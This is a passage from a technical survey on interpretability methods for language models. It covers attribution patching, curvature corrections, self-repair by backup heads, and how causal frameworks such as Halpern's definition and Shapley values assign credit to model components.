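A second backward pass gives $Hd$ directly, so they never have to write out the whole matrix. They also flag unreliable scores using the ratio of the new term's size to the ordinary score's size. For large changes, a multi-step version recalculates the gradient and the curvature along the path, much like integrated gradients.

The one-step correction cannot help with $B$. Both sides of the threshold are straight, so the curvature is zero at $A = 3$ and $A$ keeps its score of 3. Zhang and Wang do assume a smooth response, which rules out a sharp corner, and they note that common activation functions such as GeLU and SiLU are smooth. But smoothing the corner slightly makes little difference. Suppose

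$$B = \tfrac{1}{10}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{10(2.4 - A)}\big),$$

which is almost identical to the original $B$ except close to 2.4. The total effect of $A$ is still 0.60. The ordinary score is 2.99, and the correction lowers it only to 2.88, because nearly all the curvature is near 2.4. The reliability measure is 0.04. Their recommended limit is 0.3, so a researcher would trust a score that is five times too high. The multi-step version does pass through the bend. It gives 0.44 with five steps and 0.59 with ten.

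Zhang and Wang measured the curvature at three points on each path to estimate how fast it changes, and used this estimate to bound the error that remains after the correction. In the smoothed example, measurements at 3, 1.5 and 0 would miss the bend and give a bound of 0.07, although the actual error is 2.28. The bound held for 82% of the head-prompt pairs they tested in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2, it failed especially often in the first layer. These results are some evidence that sharp bends are uncommon on those factual prompts, but most heads have such small effects that the test is weak evidence about the few important ones.

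The next table gives errors for the five heads with the largest effects in each case, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, one head at a time | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
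| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |

The one-step correction made the scores for Pythia-410M much worse because the change was too large for curvature at one point to describe. Using five steps reversed most of that decline. Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B because varying each of its 1,024 heads separately would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

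The remaining errors on Pythia and Gemma are puzzling because, if only one head varies, averaging the gradient over enough steps should reproduce exact patching. Too few steps cannot fully explain the error on Pythia, since integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35.

Many of the errors that the correction fixes do not involve repair. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest effect on IOI, at 0.765, but attribution patching gives it 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The one-step correction raises its score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. This early head helps the later heads that find the name, so the gradient understates a signal that other components use. Zhang and Wang's measurement is reliable here, but they mislabel some heads, calling 9.9 a negative name-mover and 10.7 a name-mover, the reverse of their roles in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

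Zhang and Wang argue that AtP\* and GIM fall short because both account only for curvature close to the patched component, while most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. This argument applies to the attention corrections but not to GradDrop, which blocks whole later layers and so is not local in this sense. Zhang and Wang also had to write their own version of AtP\*, and they describe GradDrop differently from Kramár and colleagues, as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes. Their comparison may therefore not test the original AtP\*.

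### What counts as the right score

GIM's errors in the table are large partly because Zhang and Wang count any departure from the total effect as an error, and GIM deliberately gives redundant parts more than their total effect. Edin and colleagues remove more and more of the top-ranked parts together, so a method can score better in their test by finding both members of a redundant pair. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, where Zhang and Wang measured error over a wider set of heads, GIM had a lower error than attribution patching.

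The methods therefore differ in both what they should match and how they calculate it. The last two columns show the result of applying each method to the two small models, assuming 12 layers for AtP\*. GIM's changes have no effect on these models because neither contains softmax, normalisation or products of signals.

| Method | What its developers compare it with | $A$ with backup $B$ | $A$ with eraser $E$ |
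|---|---|---|---|
| attribution patching | replacing the component alone | 3 | 0.9 |
| AtP\* | replacing the component alone | 3 | 1.09 |
| one-step curvature correction | replacing the component alone | 3 | 0.9 |
| edge scores from blended prompts | faithfulness of the resulting circuit | 3 to the output, −2.4 to $B$ | 3 to the output, −2.1 to $E$ |
| GIM | removing the top-ranked parts together | 3 | 0.9 |

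Only the edge scores separate $A$'s contribution from the compensation in both models. Their sum is the total effect, 0.6 or 0.9 depending on the model, and $A$'s contribution alone is the direct effect.

Attribution methods that aim to match single replacements can make a repaired component harder to find as they become more accurate. With the backup, ordinary attribution patching gives $A$ a score of 3, and a perfect correction would lower it to 0.6. Similarly, a method with no approximation error would rank name-mover 9.6 near the bottom of GPT-2 small's heads, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues' exact measurements did.

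## Should a component get credit for work that another would have done?

Component $A$ writes all 3 units of the intact model's output, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.6, because $B$ then replaces most of what was lost. Exact measurements do not settle which of these numbers is $A$'s importance. Rushing and Nanda ask how to interpret a component that has a high direct effect but whose removal is perfectly repaired by later components. It could be irrelevant, or it could be important and compensated for. In discussing the Hydra effect, McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether responsibility for the output lies with the layer that has the effect in the intact model or with the parts that take over after an ablation.

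### The case for each measure

The argument for the total effect is practical. It measures how much the output falls when someone removes $A$, which here is 0.6. It also gives credit to components that work only through others. The objection is that $B$'s response never happens in normal use, so $A$ loses credit because of something the experimenter caused. McGrath and colleagues warn that a ranking by total effect does not fully reflect how the intact model computes its answer. They add that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. If so, the ranking would be least reliable for the components that matter most.

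The direct effect measures what each component wrote in the intact run, where $A$ wrote 3 and $B$ wrote 0. These amounts add up to the output, while the total effects of 0.6 and 0 do not. But the direct effect gives no credit to components that only supply input to others, and it can be misleading when an eraser cancels most of what a component writes. McGrath and colleagues conclude that if later MLPs are certain to undo part of what a layer writes, their response should count too.

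A third option is to report a component's importance only relative to which other components are present, so that $A$ has an importance of 0.6 with $B$ and 3 without it. This leaves nothing out, but each additional component in the model doubles the number of values to report for every other component.

### Preemption and overdetermination

Philosophers have long discussed causes that seem to make no difference. By the simplest test of causation, which lawyers call the but-for test, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have broken without her throw. Most people would still say that Suzy broke it. Philosophers call this preemption. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either is enough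 to break the bottle, they call it overdetermination, and neither throw passes the but-for test.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers rely on the but-for test and inherit both problems. He classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. In his account, ablation finds the active component but misses the backup until the researcher has removed the active one. But ablation finds the active component only if the backup is incomplete. If $B$ could supply all 3 units, removing $A$ would have no effect and the researcher would miss both components.

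Mueller expects overdetermination to be harder to detect, because the researcher has no known component to remove first. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise argues that, although damage after an intervention may show that a component has a role, the absence of damage may not show that it has none.

When he wrote, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thought that when components had similar effects, those effects would usually add up, making each component detectable. Somewhat more evidence exists now, including the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* measured all 45 pairs among ten IOI heads and found the strongest redundancy between induction head 5.5 and duplicate-token head 3.0, which both help detect the repeated name. Even this may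 not be a pure case, since head 5.5 comes later and could respond when head 3.0 is missing.

Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components in exchange for a fast search. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, he says, so the search would be especially likely to miss the more redundant kinds. One objection is that effects in neural networks come in degrees, so a partly redundant component should still have a small effect. Mueller answers that researchers then apply a threshold, which reduces each effect to a yes or no.

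His remedies include searching over sets of components and forcing high activations into inactive ones. The second remedy would find $B$, since making it write 2.4 raises the output by 2.4. But it would also find the idle component $N$ for the same reason, even though $N$ never writes anything by itself, so forcing an activation shows only that a component could affect the answer.

Mueller's other concern is that dependence does not always carry through a chain of causes. In his example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder is not why the hiker survived. Ablation with repair has the same structure. Removing $A$ makes $B$ write, and $B$'s output keeps the answer right, but removing $A$ is not why the answer is right.

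### What Halpern's definition gives for $A$ and $B$

McGrath and colleagues suggest the framework of actual causality as a way to assign responsibility. It deals with the causes of a particular event, such as one smoker's cancer, and not with general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a version with three conditions. One or more variables $X$ having the value $x$ is an actual cause of an event if:

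1. $X$ did have the value $x$, and the event did happen.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the event does not happen when we hold that set at its actual values and change $X$.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

The second condition solves the problem of the rocks. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. If we take away Billy's throw, the bottle breaks no matter which facts we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

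To apply the definition to the two-component model, we need a yes-or-no event, so we use whether the model prefers the right answer, meaning that the margin is above 0. $B$ actually wrote 0. If we hold $B$ at 0 and set $A$ to 0, the margin falls to 0 and the model no longer prefers the right answer, so $A$ is a cause. $B$ is not a cause, because it can only write 0 or more, and writing more would raise the margin. It is not part of a joint cause either, because $A$ meets the second condition alone.

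The result depends on which event we are explaining. If we ask why the margin was exactly 3, $B$'s inactivity is also a cause, since the margin would have been 5.4 if $B$ had written 2.4.

The definition includes both effects as special cases. Holding nothing fixed gives the but-for test, which corresponds to the total effect, and holding every other component fixed corresponds to the direct effect. A component can qualify as a cause in either case, or with only some of the others held fixed. $A$ therefore counts as a cause despite its backup, and a duplicate-token head can count despite having no direct effect.

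Credit also depends on which variables the researcher chooses. Suppose the researcher records only whether $A$ and $B$ are present and whether the answer is right. The answer is right if either is present, just as either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire. Halpern's definition then treats $A$ and $B$ as a joint cause, with each only a part of it. These data don't show which component did the work and which was only a backup. To find out, the researcher has to look at what $B$ wrote in the intact run.

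Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and that the best he can do is show that his is useful.

A yes-or-no verdict is limited for language models because it doesn't distinguish a component that writes 3 from one that writes 0.3 if both can change the answer. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a graded measure that Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004. A cause has responsibility $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the cause. $A$ gets 1, because $B$ only has to stay at 0. Each head in a two-input OR gate gets ½, because the other head has to be switched off first.

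Checking the definition also takes a lot of computation, because for one head in GPT-2 small there are $2^{143}$ sets of other heads that we might hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues average over randomly drawn sets instead of searching for one suitable set, but they acknowledge that sampling can miss a cause that only a few sets reveal. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses Halpern's definition to explain neural networks' predictions. McGrath and colleagues suggested applying the definition to self-repair but did not do so.

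### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, shares the credit among all components. We start with every component ablated, restore them one at a time, and record how much each one adds when it joins. A component's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the components in $S$ are present, and there are $n$ components, then

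$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The two-component model has only two orders:

| Order | $A$ adds | $B$ adds |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, then $B$ | 3 | 0 |
| $B$, then $A$ | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| **average** | **1.8** | **1.2** |

Each component gets its total effect plus half of the 2.4 interaction between them. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses Shapley values to share credit among whole models working together, lists four properties that no other rule has in combination. The shares add up to the full output, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes any outcome gets nothing, and shares add when games are combined. $N$ therefore gets 0, and $B$ gets 40% of the credit for a run in which it wrote nothing.

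Urbaniak and colleagues criticise this kind of result with an invented bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects all other applicants. It rejects Alice, who has a bad credit score. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, tends to divide the blame about equally between her gender and her credit score, although the bank never looked at the score. Urbaniak and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's reliance on correlations and its failure to consider which causal route was active. In the two-component example, $B$ still gets credit for an inactive route, even though the example relies on interventions rather than correlations.

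$A$'s share also depends on how many backups are available. Suppose we add a second backup that supplies 2.4 only when both $A$ and $B$ are missing. The intact run and $A$'s direct and total effects stay the same, but $A$'s Shapley value falls from 1.8 to 1.4. With $n$ such backups, including $B$, it is $0.6 + 2.4/(n+1)$, which approaches the total effect as $n$ grows.

Shapley values also cannot distinguish preemption from overdetermination. If $A$ always writes 3, $B$ always writes 2.4, and the model outputs the larger of the two, every combination of components gives the same output as before. The shares are therefore again 1.8 and 1.2, although $B$ is now always active.

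The exact calculation requires one measurement for every combination of components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) keeps this manageable by dividing credit among only the three inputs of an attention head (its queries, keys and values), which takes eight measurements. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small would have about $2.2\times10^{43}$ combinations. Researchers can instead estimate the values from a sample of orders, but they may miss a backup that acts only in rare combinations.

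### Does repair change which components enter a circuit?

Rushing and Nanda think the dispute often matters less in practice, because someone drawing a circuit only has to decide whether a component belongs in it, not how large its effect is. They describe importance as extremely heavy-tailed: a few components have effects far larger than the rest. Even a large proportional reduction would then leave those few above the threshold for inclusion. Suppose three components have direct effects of 3, 0.3 and 0.01, the threshold is 0.1, and repair removes 80% of each effect. The first still qualifies at 0.6, but the second drops out at 0.06. The third was already below the threshold before repair.

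They name several exceptions. Repair can fully offset the loss of a component or even exceed it, particularly on narrow sets of prompts or with certain tools. If some components are repaired much more than others, researchers may also wrongly include or exclude those near the cutoff for inclusion.

Results from the narrow IOI task support both the argument and the exceptions. Based on Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures for single removals, a threshold of 0.2 on the loss in margin would keep name-movers 9.9 and 10.0 despite the repair. But removing 9.6 improves the margin, so a search for helpful heads would reject it, and a search that ignored the sign would include it for the wrong reason.

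The argument is weaker for backups such as 10.10 and 10.2, which the same threshold would exclude. Heavy tails keep a strong component above the threshold even when its effect is partly hidden, but not a component whose effect is small until something else fails.

### Does a component that matters have the role we give it?

A large effect after removal is also weak evidence of what a component does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. He separates four kinds of evidence:

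- Removing the head damages one type of problem more than the others.
- A simple classifier can read task information from the head's output.
- After an ablation, putting back the head's original output repairs the damage.
- Moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model carry out the first operation.

One head in Qwen2.5-7B did well on the first three when the model added and subtracted clock times. Restoring its output across the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. The corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the head was carrying general information about the prompt, not the instruction to add.

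Quirke's main comparison includes eight heads or groups of heads whose damage he could repair by restoring their output over the prompt, but none of them transferred the operation. He ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, and he does not rule out that the heads carry such an instruction. As a check, he inserted a vector already known to represent a task. It raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. The method may therefore be too weak to override an explicit request.

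Self-repair could also make a transfer fail. In the version of the two-component model with Mary and John prompts, moving $A$'s output from a John prompt into a Mary prompt does not change the answer from "Mary", because $B$ overrides the moved output. $A$ therefore fails the transfer test even though it writes the whole answer in every normal run. Quirke's transfer results do not show whether later components responded this way.

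### Matching the measure to the question

The measures conflict only if we expect them all to answer the same question.

| Question | What to measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the answer in this run? | direct effects, plus Halpern's test for components that work through others | $A$ wrote 3 and $B$ wrote 0 |
| What will this edit do? | the total effect of that same edit | removing $A$ lowers the margin by 0.6 |
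| What must we remove to disable the behaviour? | the joint effect of removing a component and its backups | removing $A$ leaves 2.4, and removing both leaves 0 |

To predict what an edit will do, we have to test the same kind of edit. We can't predict what retraining a head's weights will do from the total effect of deleting its output. Mueller cites a 2023 result by Hase and colleagues that the places where causal tests locate a behaviour are not the best places to edit it, and he asks whether missed causes could be part of the reason.

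Either of $A$'s effects could mislead a researcher who wants to disable a behaviour. The direct effect of 3 suggests that removing $A$ will be enough, while the total effect of 0.6 suggests that $A$ is hardly worth removing. Shapley values rank both $A$ and $B$ above $N$, which makes them useful for choosing which components to remove together, although they don't predict the result of any particular removal.
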